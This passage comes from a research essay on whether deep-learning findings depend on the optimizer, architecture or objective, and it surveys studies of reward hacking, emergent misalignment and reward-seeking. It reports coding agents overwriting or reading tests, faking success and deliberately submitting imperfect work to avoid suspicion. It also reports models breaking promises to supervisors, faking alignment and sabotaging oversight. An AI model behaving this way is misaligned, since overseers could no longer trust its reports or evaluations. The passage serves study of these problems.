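Some exact results exist for neural networks, though they are harder to get. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarizes work showing that gradient descent favours smaller weights with squared error and large margins with the logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy. Large margins keep the training examples far from the boundary where the answer changes. The solution that training reaches therefore depends on the objective as well as the optimizer.

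Selection by the optimizer is a possible confound mainly for findings about inputs where the training data do not determine the answer, such as Steinhardt's claim about out-of-distribution behaviour. It is a less likely explanation for behaviour that any model must show to fit the data well.

### Variants of gradient descent

The third method in the table is a simplified version of Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. It reaches the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to Adam and Muon. It constructs a problem whose solutions form separate regions, and Adam and Muon are most strongly biased toward different regions.

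The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimizers too much by their speed. It says they should study the kinds of solution each optimizer reaches and design new optimizers that produce desired properties. If the paper is right, "gradient descent" may be too broad a description of the shared factor behind some findings.

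Even the step size can matter. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a trade-off between solutions with a small norm and flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. A similar trade-off appeared with several optimizers in experiments on small sets of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, though with exceptions. With Muon and cross-entropy, for example, large steps still fitted the training data but produced an enormous loss on test images.

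A comparison of optimizers needs a baseline, because two runs with the same optimizer can also differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs at each of several model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the random numbers used in training. The smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they began. Larger models grew more alike late in training, but on rare words the runs ended further apart than they started. With only one run each of Adam and Muon, a researcher could mistake this variation for an effect of the optimizer.

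### Training by guesswork

The most direct way to remove the optimizer's influence is guess-and-check, which draws parameters at random until some fit the training data. In the two-weight example, suppose we draw both weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the pairs that fit the example. Their average is (1, 2), the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. But individual pairs are scattered along the line of solutions, and their predictions for (1, 0) have a standard deviation of about 0.9.

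Guesswork could therefore resemble gradient descent on average. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested how close the resemblance is in neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. The researchers trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible ways to label those 100 images.

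Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often randomly drawn networks that fit the training images would produce each labelling. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random networks. They concluded that the architecture's bias towards simple functions mostly explains why networks generalize (perform well on new data), and that the optimizer makes a smaller difference. However, drawing random networks that fit 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so the random-network figures come from a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

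Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), sampled networks using very small training sets and found that guess-and-check and another gradient-free method reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this similarity to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They fitted 2,000 networks with each method to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard starting scale, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check barely changed. The original weights were so large that once a network classified every training image correctly, the loss was tiny and training almost stopped.

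Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to the optimizer. Adding layers tended to hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or made little difference, so they attributed that effect to the architecture.

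These tests have to be small. A random labelling of 16 images into two classes is right about once in 65,000 tries, and each extra image doubles the number of tries needed, so nobody can train a language model by guess-and-check.

### What theory says about random solutions

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified neural network whose task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that as such a network gets wider, guess-and-check becomes no better at generalizing than drawing weights without looking at the data. This holds for several kinds of network, including purely linear ones. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalizes well in such cases, so the new result completed the first proof that networks can need gradient descent to generalize.

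They also proved the opposite for depth. In a linear network whose weights are drawn from a suitable distribution, adding layers makes guess-and-check generalize better, until it generalizes perfectly. Whether gradient descent is necessary therefore depends on the shape of the network.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gave a more general reason why random solutions can work. Suppose a small network could explain the data, but we train a wider and deeper one. The larger network can reproduce the smaller one in a vast number of ways, because many of its parameters can vary without affecting the result. Solutions that behave like the small network may therefore occupy much more of the parameter space than solutions that memorize the data.

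Madhow and Wang proved that, with high probability, a randomly drawn solution has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, compared with about 10 million parameters in the large network. The bound grows with W, so it does not guarantee good results for a very wide network trained on few examples. It also requires a small network that explains the data, and nobody knows how small that network would be for human language.

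### Fine-tuning language models without backpropagation

Evolution strategies work at a much larger scale than guess-and-check. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scored the copies on the task. They then updated the model by

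θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zₙεₙ,

where N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ is its score relative to the others, and α sets the step size. The model moves towards noise that helped and away from noise that hurt, without using backpropagation.

The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues used PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use gradient descent. The GRPO figures are for groups of 30 answers per question.

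| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies also did best on the other four models, so improvement on this task does not depend on backpropagation.

A second task is more relevant to safety findings. Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, whether or not the answers were right. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without that penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no nonsense from them in four runs at each of two settings.

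They suggest that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of similar models, so a trick that works only at one precise parameter setting scores poorly. This remains a hypothesis, and the test covered only one model on one task. A stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, and other evolved systems have exploited their rewards. The result suggests that the optimizer affects how often reward hacking occurs, but it does not show that reward hacking requires gradient descent.

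Evolution strategies are also closer to gradient descent than they look. On average, their update points in the direction that most increases the expected score of the noisy copies, so it is a rough estimate of a gradient. In the two-weight example, they would move the weights towards the line of solutions much as gradient descent does. But noise along that line does not affect the score, so the weights would wander along it instead of staying near (1, 2).

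*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO for training language models on a reasoning task. In two models, the total distance the parameters moved under evolution strategies was within 4% of the prediction for a random walk. GRPO did not follow this pattern, which suggests that its updates were confined to a few directions. The two methods can therefore reach similar accuracy through very different changes to the parameters.

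Those changes may affect what a model retains. In the length experiment, models tuned by evolution strategies gave answers closer to the original model's than GRPO-tuned models did at similar reward. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested more datasets and found that continued training with evolution strategies made models lose earlier abilities. It criticizes Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and not examining this loss thoroughly.

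All these models were pretrained with gradient descent, so a weakness that remains after tuning with evolution strategies may be left over from pretraining. A model trained without gradients from the start would be a much better test, but none of these studies trained one.

### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but came from very different processes. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. Each network draws one picture by computing a colour for every position. Kumar and colleagues took the architecture of an evolved network that draws a skull, gave it new random weights, and trained it with SGD until it drew an effectively identical skull.

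The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and changing certain single weights altered a recognizable feature, such as how wide the mouth opened. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's disorganized pattern a fractured entangled representation, and suspect that it also occurs in large models and limits how well they generalize.

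The experiment changed more than the optimizer. Picbreeder users followed whatever interested them and had no fixed target, whereas SGD had to reproduce a finished picture. Evolution built up the network piece by piece, while SGD started with the complete architecture. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution aimed at a fixed target would often produce the same disorder, and that SGD used in a more open-ended way might produce less. To separate these factors, researchers would have to test both optimizers with and without a fixed target.

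Even so, the comparison shows that networks can behave identically but be organized differently inside. A claim about their internal computations could therefore fail under a new training method even if claims about their outputs still hold.

### What a method without gradients would change

Researchers disagree about whether the optimizer or the loss landscape mainly determines which solution training finds. The loss landscape is the error at every possible setting of the parameters, so it depends on the architecture, data and objective. If solutions that generalize well occupy most of the space of good fits, almost any method that fits the data should find one. Most findings about generalization would then survive a switch to a method without gradients, provided that the architecture, data and objective stayed the same. If the optimizer mainly determines the solution, those findings would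 survive only if the new method happened to find the same kinds of solutions.

The experiment by Peleg and Hein supports a mixture of the two. Guess-and-check reached 82.8%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping, and SGD with a good initialization added 13.5 points. In that setting, the optimizer accounted for less than a third of the improvement over chance. That share may not hold for modern networks, which are much wider and deeper. Width increased the advantage of gradient descent in both Peleg and Hein's experiments and the theory of Alexander and colleagues, but depth reduced it in the theory.

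Most of this evidence also concerns average accuracy on ordinary test data. Two methods could match on 100 images of digits and still differ on one input in ten thousand, or on adversarial inputs. The case for the landscape is therefore weaker for many safety findings than for generalization.

The prediction also depends on how the new method works. Evolution strategies still make small improvements from a starting point, and builders starting afresh would probably rediscover an optimizer of this broad kind. A program search such as AlexNot also changes the architecture, so it isolates the optimizer's effect less well.

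Simon and colleagues count behaviours that appear across many deep learning systems as evidence that a general theory is possible. But their definition of deep learning includes a gradient-based learning rule, so these behaviours may be universal among systems trained by gradient descent but not among all learning systems.

### Architecture as a shared factor

The architecture affects which solution an optimizer reaches, even when it does not change what a model can represent. In the two-weight example, suppose the model stores a number u and uses 3u as its second weight. It can make the same predictions as before, but gradient descent from zero now ends with w₁ ≈ 0.14 and w₂ ≈ 2.43, so its prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.14. A finding common to many transformers could likewise come from the combination of transformers and gradient descent.

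Architecture can also make models look alike before they learn anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal representations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA),

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where each row of X and Y holds one model's internal values for a problem, after subtracting the averages, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and is 1 if one model's representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's.

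The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while the same architectures with random parameters averaged 0.864. A second measure, how often two models agree on which problems are most similar, also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes the models less similar. At the least, a high score is poor evidence that two models learned the same thing unless it exceeds the score of untrained models.

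However, CKA is known to change in some cases when a model's behaviour does not, and it can be misleadingly close to 1 when there are few examples relative to the number of internal values. The second problem is a risk here because each model has more than 800 values per layer. The score also depends heavily on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang report 0.875 for the layers before the point where a probe can start to predict whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 for the layers after it. Their trained models averaged 0.830 on easy problems, below the untrained score of 0.864, and 0.897 on hard problems, above it.

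The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Shang and colleagues compared the steps between concepts and found that transformers hardly agreed until they were trained. Untrained transformers may therefore agree roughly on which inputs resemble each other, while the finer relations between concepts appear only with training.

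## Shared objectives and reward hacking

The objective is harder to classify than the data or the optimizer because only part of it is inherited. Developers copy loss formulas from earlier work, as they copy code. But anyone who trains a system needs something to measure, and people can rarely measure everything they want. Changing the formula should remove a finding that comes from the formula itself, but a finding that comes from the need for a measurable score should appear wherever there is training.

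### Three objectives and the test of starting afresh

Next-word prediction is partly inherited from earlier systems. Builders without predecessors would probably still train systems to predict missing parts of their data, because the data supply the right answers without labeling, but they might not choose text or cross-entropy. Suppose the next word is "sat" 70% of the time and "slept" otherwise, and the model gives "sat" a probability of p. The average cross-entropy is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), and the average squared error is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². Both are lowest at p = 0.7, but cross-entropy grows without limit for confident mistakes, while squared error never exceeds 1. A finding that comes from matching the frequencies in human text should therefore survive a switch between them, but a finding that comes from the heavy penalty for ruling out a word that then appears might not.

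Human-preference reward is harder to classify because it is partly inherited and partly required by the developers' goal. Developers usually show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a network that gives each answer a score r, modelling the probability that people prefer A to B as 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). They then train the assistant towards higher scores. Developers inherit the formula and the instructions to raters, but anyone building a system to please people would need people's judgements in some form. Those judgements aren't needed to build a system that finds proofs or good Go moves. Flattery might therefore recur among assistants for as long as developers train them on approval, yet never appear in a system rewarded only by a proof checker.

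"Some measurable proxy" comes closest to passing the test. Gradient descent, evolution strategies and program search all need a way to rank candidates. Even on Picbreeder, where people bred pictures with no fixed target, users ranked the pictures by choosing among them. However, a proxy causes trouble only if it leaves out something the designers care about. Winning is nearly all that anyone wants from a Go program, so a score based on wins leaves out very little.

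A simple calculation shows why this pressure does not depend on the training method. Let a candidate's score be S = V + E, where V is what the designers value and E is everything else that affects the score. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero. Among candidates with score S, the average of V is then

S × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²),

where the σ² terms are the variances of V and E. If the variances are equal, half of a high score comes from E, whether gradient descent, mutation or a person produced the candidates. This describes disappointing results more than outright hacks. A hack is a candidate with a very large E and little V, and whether the system can find one depends on the task and on its abilities.

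### Evolved programs, a racing boat and coding agents

Reward hacking also occurs in evolutionary algorithms that use neither gradients nor training on human text. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples from researchers. Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking, but some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. Another team wanted a six-legged robot to walk with different amounts of foot contact, and thought that walking with none was impossible. The algorithm produced a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

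Charles Ofria wanted to prevent mutations that made his digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. When Ofria made those inputs resemble the main environment's, organisms evolved that copied faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

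GenProg, which repairs software by evolving changes to it, came even closer to what coding agents do now. In one experiment, each candidate's score depended on how well its output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and the scoring code then gave it full marks.

Game-playing agents were trained with gradients but still without human text. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets, and the designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

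Coding agents are trained with gradients and on human text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes several recent cases of reward hacking. When the evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested under that setup. An Anthropic model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

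| | GenProg | Racing boat | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves the system | Mutation and selection | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Training on human text | None | None | Pretraining |
| What the designers wanted | A repaired program | A finished race | A solved task |
| What the score measured | Match with a file of answers | Points from targets | Passing tests |
| What the system did | Deleted the file | Circled in a lagoon | Changed or read the tests |

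All three settings have a score that leaves something out, a procedure that favours higher scores, and enough attempts to find the gap. Not all of them use gradient descent, text or neural networks, so none of these is necessary for reward hacking in general. The evolutionary cases are anecdotes that researchers remembered because they were surprising, so they show that hacking can happen without those factors but not how often. GenProg also used some human material, because it edited programs that people wrote.

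A controlled comparison confirms that the score affects how language models behave. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks but with different graders. The copy whose grader missed changes to the tests was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. Since nothing else differed, the weakness of the first grader caused the cheating.

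### One description, several mechanisms

In all three settings, training makes behaviour that raises the score more common, but what happens inside the system can be very different. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer. The boat hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A coding model might seek reward without hacking if it leaves the tests alone only because it expects the grader to catch any tampering.

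The finding that optimization exploits gaps in a score is therefore convergent, but it is as broad as the claim that organisms find ways to keep warm. The claim that models think about their graders and try to please them is narrower and more useful, but neither the boat nor Ofria's organisms support it. Citing them as early examples of the same problem supports only the broad claim.

### Do reward hackers become broadly misaligned?

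A much stronger claim is that learning to hack rewards makes a model malicious in general. It builds on *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which taught GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. The method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written example answers. All 6,000 examples were about programming, yet the model began to say that AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

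Wang and colleagues produced general misalignment with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also through reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

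In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic linked emergent misalignment to reward hacking. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own pipeline. Once the model learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Preventing the cheating stopped this other misbehavior, and so did varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment even though the model still cheated, so the harm depends partly on how the model interprets the cheating.

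Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published an open version, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The tasks were programming contest problems with three built-in ways to cheat.

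All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheating methods, even though it also asked the models not to use them. With synthetic documents instead, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The highest average misalignment score with documents alone was 12.8%, for one run of the smaller Olmo model. Almost 11 of those 12.8 points came from one of the six tests averaged, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A control model trained the same way but without the opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

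Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise.

Another team in 2026 left out the descriptions and let the models discover how to cheat. It trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, by reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks. The models found many ways to cheat, such as overwriting tests, reading the expected answers and redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded. GPT-OSS also replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat.

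Both models also cheated more on new tasks but showed almost no broad misalignment. Their scores on the six tests from the Anthropic study stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training. The team then tried to cause misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating evil and forbade it. The models cheated less for a while, then resumed cheating, and their misalignment scores hardly changed. Yet both models became broadly misaligned when the team trained them with supervised fine-tuning, as Betley and colleagues had done.

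| Training | Description of cheating supplied | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on examples of insecure code | No | Yes |
| o3-mini rewarded for inaccurate answers | No | Yes |
| o3-mini rewarded by a weak test grader | No | 0% on the main test, but more deception |
| Anthropic's model on its own coding tasks | Prompt or documents | Yes |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on contest problems | Prompt or documents | Inconsistent |
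| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks | No | Almost none |

In test scenarios where it could remove safety oversight, the o3-mini model with the weak grader scored 33% for sabotage, compared with 10% for the model with the strict grader. It was also more likely to give confident answers that would have required tools it did not have (27% against 17%). A model that learns to cheat can therefore become dishonest in related ways without becoming broadly malicious.

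### The part played by text and characters

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o's internal activity. They broke that activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable theme, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature stood out in every misaligned model. In ordinary pretraining text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features concerned sarcasm and satire.

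They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because imitating them helps the model predict the examples. Those characters also have other bad habits, which show up in unrelated conversations. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned o3-mini models.

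If this is right, emergent misalignment depends on inherited data as well as the objective. GPT-4o, Olmo and Kimi K2.5 all learned from text in which people who do one bad thing tend to do others, so finding the effect in all three is poor evidence that it would occur in a system that had never read such text. This account also explains why a legitimate reason for the insecure code, or permission to cheat, can prevent the effect, since the same behaviour then no longer suggests a bad character.

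The team that trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS considered several explanations for its own result:

- **The models.** They may have the wrong kind of personality for the effect. But both became misaligned through supervised fine-tuning, and Golechha and colleagues saw some misalignment in GPT-OSS after reinforcement learning.
- **The variety of tricks.** A model with only a few ways to cheat might come to see itself as a cheater, whereas one with many might just learn a set of techniques. The team admits that it thought of this after seeing the results.
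- **The tasks.** Nearly all of them concerned software. But earlier studies had produced broad misalignment from software tasks alone.
- **The training.** It may have been too short or badly tuned, especially for Kimi K2.5. GPT-OSS, however, learned to cheat very reliably.
- **The missing descriptions.** Synthetic documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait that bad AI systems have. Anthropic's model also became misaligned without the documents, but in that version the prompt described the cheating, which may have had a similar effect.

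The last explanation fits the table best. Among the experiments on hacking tests, the two that supplied a description produced at least some broad misalignment, while the two that didn't supply one produced almost none. This is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways. Golechha and colleagues offer a related hypothesis that open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does, and they propose adding text about AI safety to test it. The results of filtering out text about AI, described earlier, also suggest that such text affects how models behave.

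The difference between the training methods may matter too. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model reproduce answers it would never have written, whereas reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behavior the model already shows occasionally. If a model almost never plays a villain while it cheats, reinforcement learning has little of that behavior to strengthen. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard version, but in the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o, safety training made no clear difference.

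An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both factors independently. Researchers would train one model on documents that describe cheating as wicked, another on documents that describe it neutrally, and a third on neither. They would then give one copy of each model the same reinforcement learning and another copy the same supervised fine-tuning. They would also have to report runs that show no effect, since several earlier attempts to produce the effect reportedly failed and went unpublished.

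### Models that side with the grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the styles, their measure is

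Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative),

where R is how often the copy uses f, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described what people and graders like, never how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

They applied this to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The measure increased during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, but changed comparatively little for other conflicts, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase was therefore not just a result of later models being more responsive to the documents in general.

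An honesty test gave more worrying results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It became no less honest when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, but believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise. Whether it behaved well therefore depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

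The comparison isolates further training on the objective unusually well, because all four stages came from the same pretrained model. But it is a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and did not find the effect. The effect may be specific to certain training runs. The method may also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

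Højmark and colleagues also tested reward hackers that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had made from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. On a set of short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the GPT-OSS hacker and 33 for the original model. The shift was 15 points for the Kimi K2.5 hacker and 2 for its original. These shifts seem to conflict with the other team's view that its models had learned a set of tricks instead of a general drive for reward. That team's models often failed to look for weaknesses in unfamiliar tasks, and did best where the scoring was obvious. The two results are compatible if reward hackers readily follow a grader's preferences when they know them, but make little effort to discover them.

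Siding with the grader is also different from emergent misalignment, because a model can learn to break promises for reward without adopting a malicious character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that o3 reasoned more about its graders as training progressed. They also ran some of the standard questions for emergent misalignment and found no misaligned answers.

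### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A behaviour can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z records whether an attempt shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies the chance of repeating that attempt, and bars denote averages. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and w is 1.5 for those attempts and 1 for the others. Then w̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Dividing the covariance by w̄ shows that the trait becomes about 7 percentage points more common. If no attempt shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

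In a small simulation, the paper kept the reward function the same and varied two other settings, including the correlation between a trait and the quality that earned reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The simulation stored a separate probability for each action. In a neural network, reinforcing one action also changes the probabilities of others, so the simple equation may leave out part of the effect.

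Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasizes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies left by earlier training. Training on the same objective could therefore produce different results in models with different pretraining, and similar results in models that inherited the same tendencies from human text.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

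Suppose a fixed compute budget allows 1,000 attempts, divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward at most 100 times, but a strategy that works in all of them can earn it up to 1,000 times. With 100 environments, the trick's maximum falls to 10, while the general strategy's stays at 1,000. "Work out what the grader rewards and do it" is a general strategy. So is "do what the user intended", provided that the graders reward it consistently. More variety does not by itself favor either strategy, but every grader that rewards something unintended gives reward-seeking an advantage.

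*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The variety required is related to the initial frequency of reward-seeking by an approximate power law.

The experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS is at most weak evidence against this. Its models still seemed to learn separate tricks on tasks more varied than those of Golechha and colleagues, but nearly all of its tasks were about software, and the two experiments differed in much besides variety. A fair test would give copies of one model the same amount of training on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, then measure reward-seeking in each copy.

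### What to expect from new systems

These claims lead to different predictions for the next language models and for systems that learn only from their own experience, such as those Ineffable Intelligence plans to build.

| Claim | Language model with more varied reinforcement learning | System trained only on its own experience |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization exploits gaps in a score | Hacking wherever the checks leave a gap that the model can find | The same, though the hacks may look unfamiliar |
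| Reward hackers become broadly misaligned | Depends on whether earlier text and training associate cheating with bad characters | No effect of this kind, because there are no characters to imitate |
| Reinforcement learning makes models side with the grader | More of it as training continues | Only if the system develops a concept of a grader |
| Variety favours general strategies | More reward-seeking for the same computation | More general strategies, with reward-seeking among them only if it sometimes occurs by chance |

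Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to develop a concept of its grader, since the grader determines its reward. All the models they tested had been trained on human text about graders and tests, so their experiments cannot show whether a system would form the concept without such text. If a system trained without human text began to reason about its grader, that would be strong evidence that reward-seeking is convergent. Stricter grading should reduce reward hacking in either kind of system, but it would not necessarily make a model less focused on what the grader rewards.

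## Adversarial examples traced through each shared factor

Adversarial examples are Steinhardt's first example of a finding that carries over. They are useful for comparing shared factors because researchers have looked for them in many systems besides ordinary image classifiers, including decision trees, a Go program trained by self-play, and untrained networks, as well as in people. Each of these cases lacks at least one factor that ordinary image classifiers share.

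### Definition and discovery

Suppose a classifier f gives the right answer for a picture x. An adversarial example is an altered picture x′ for which

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

although the true class has not changed. The limit ε keeps the alteration small. Brightness in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255, and researchers often allow a change of 4 or 8 steps. In one famous case, a change of less than one step made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

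Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in 2013. They also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another that has a different architecture or was trained on different pictures. Researchers call this transfer.

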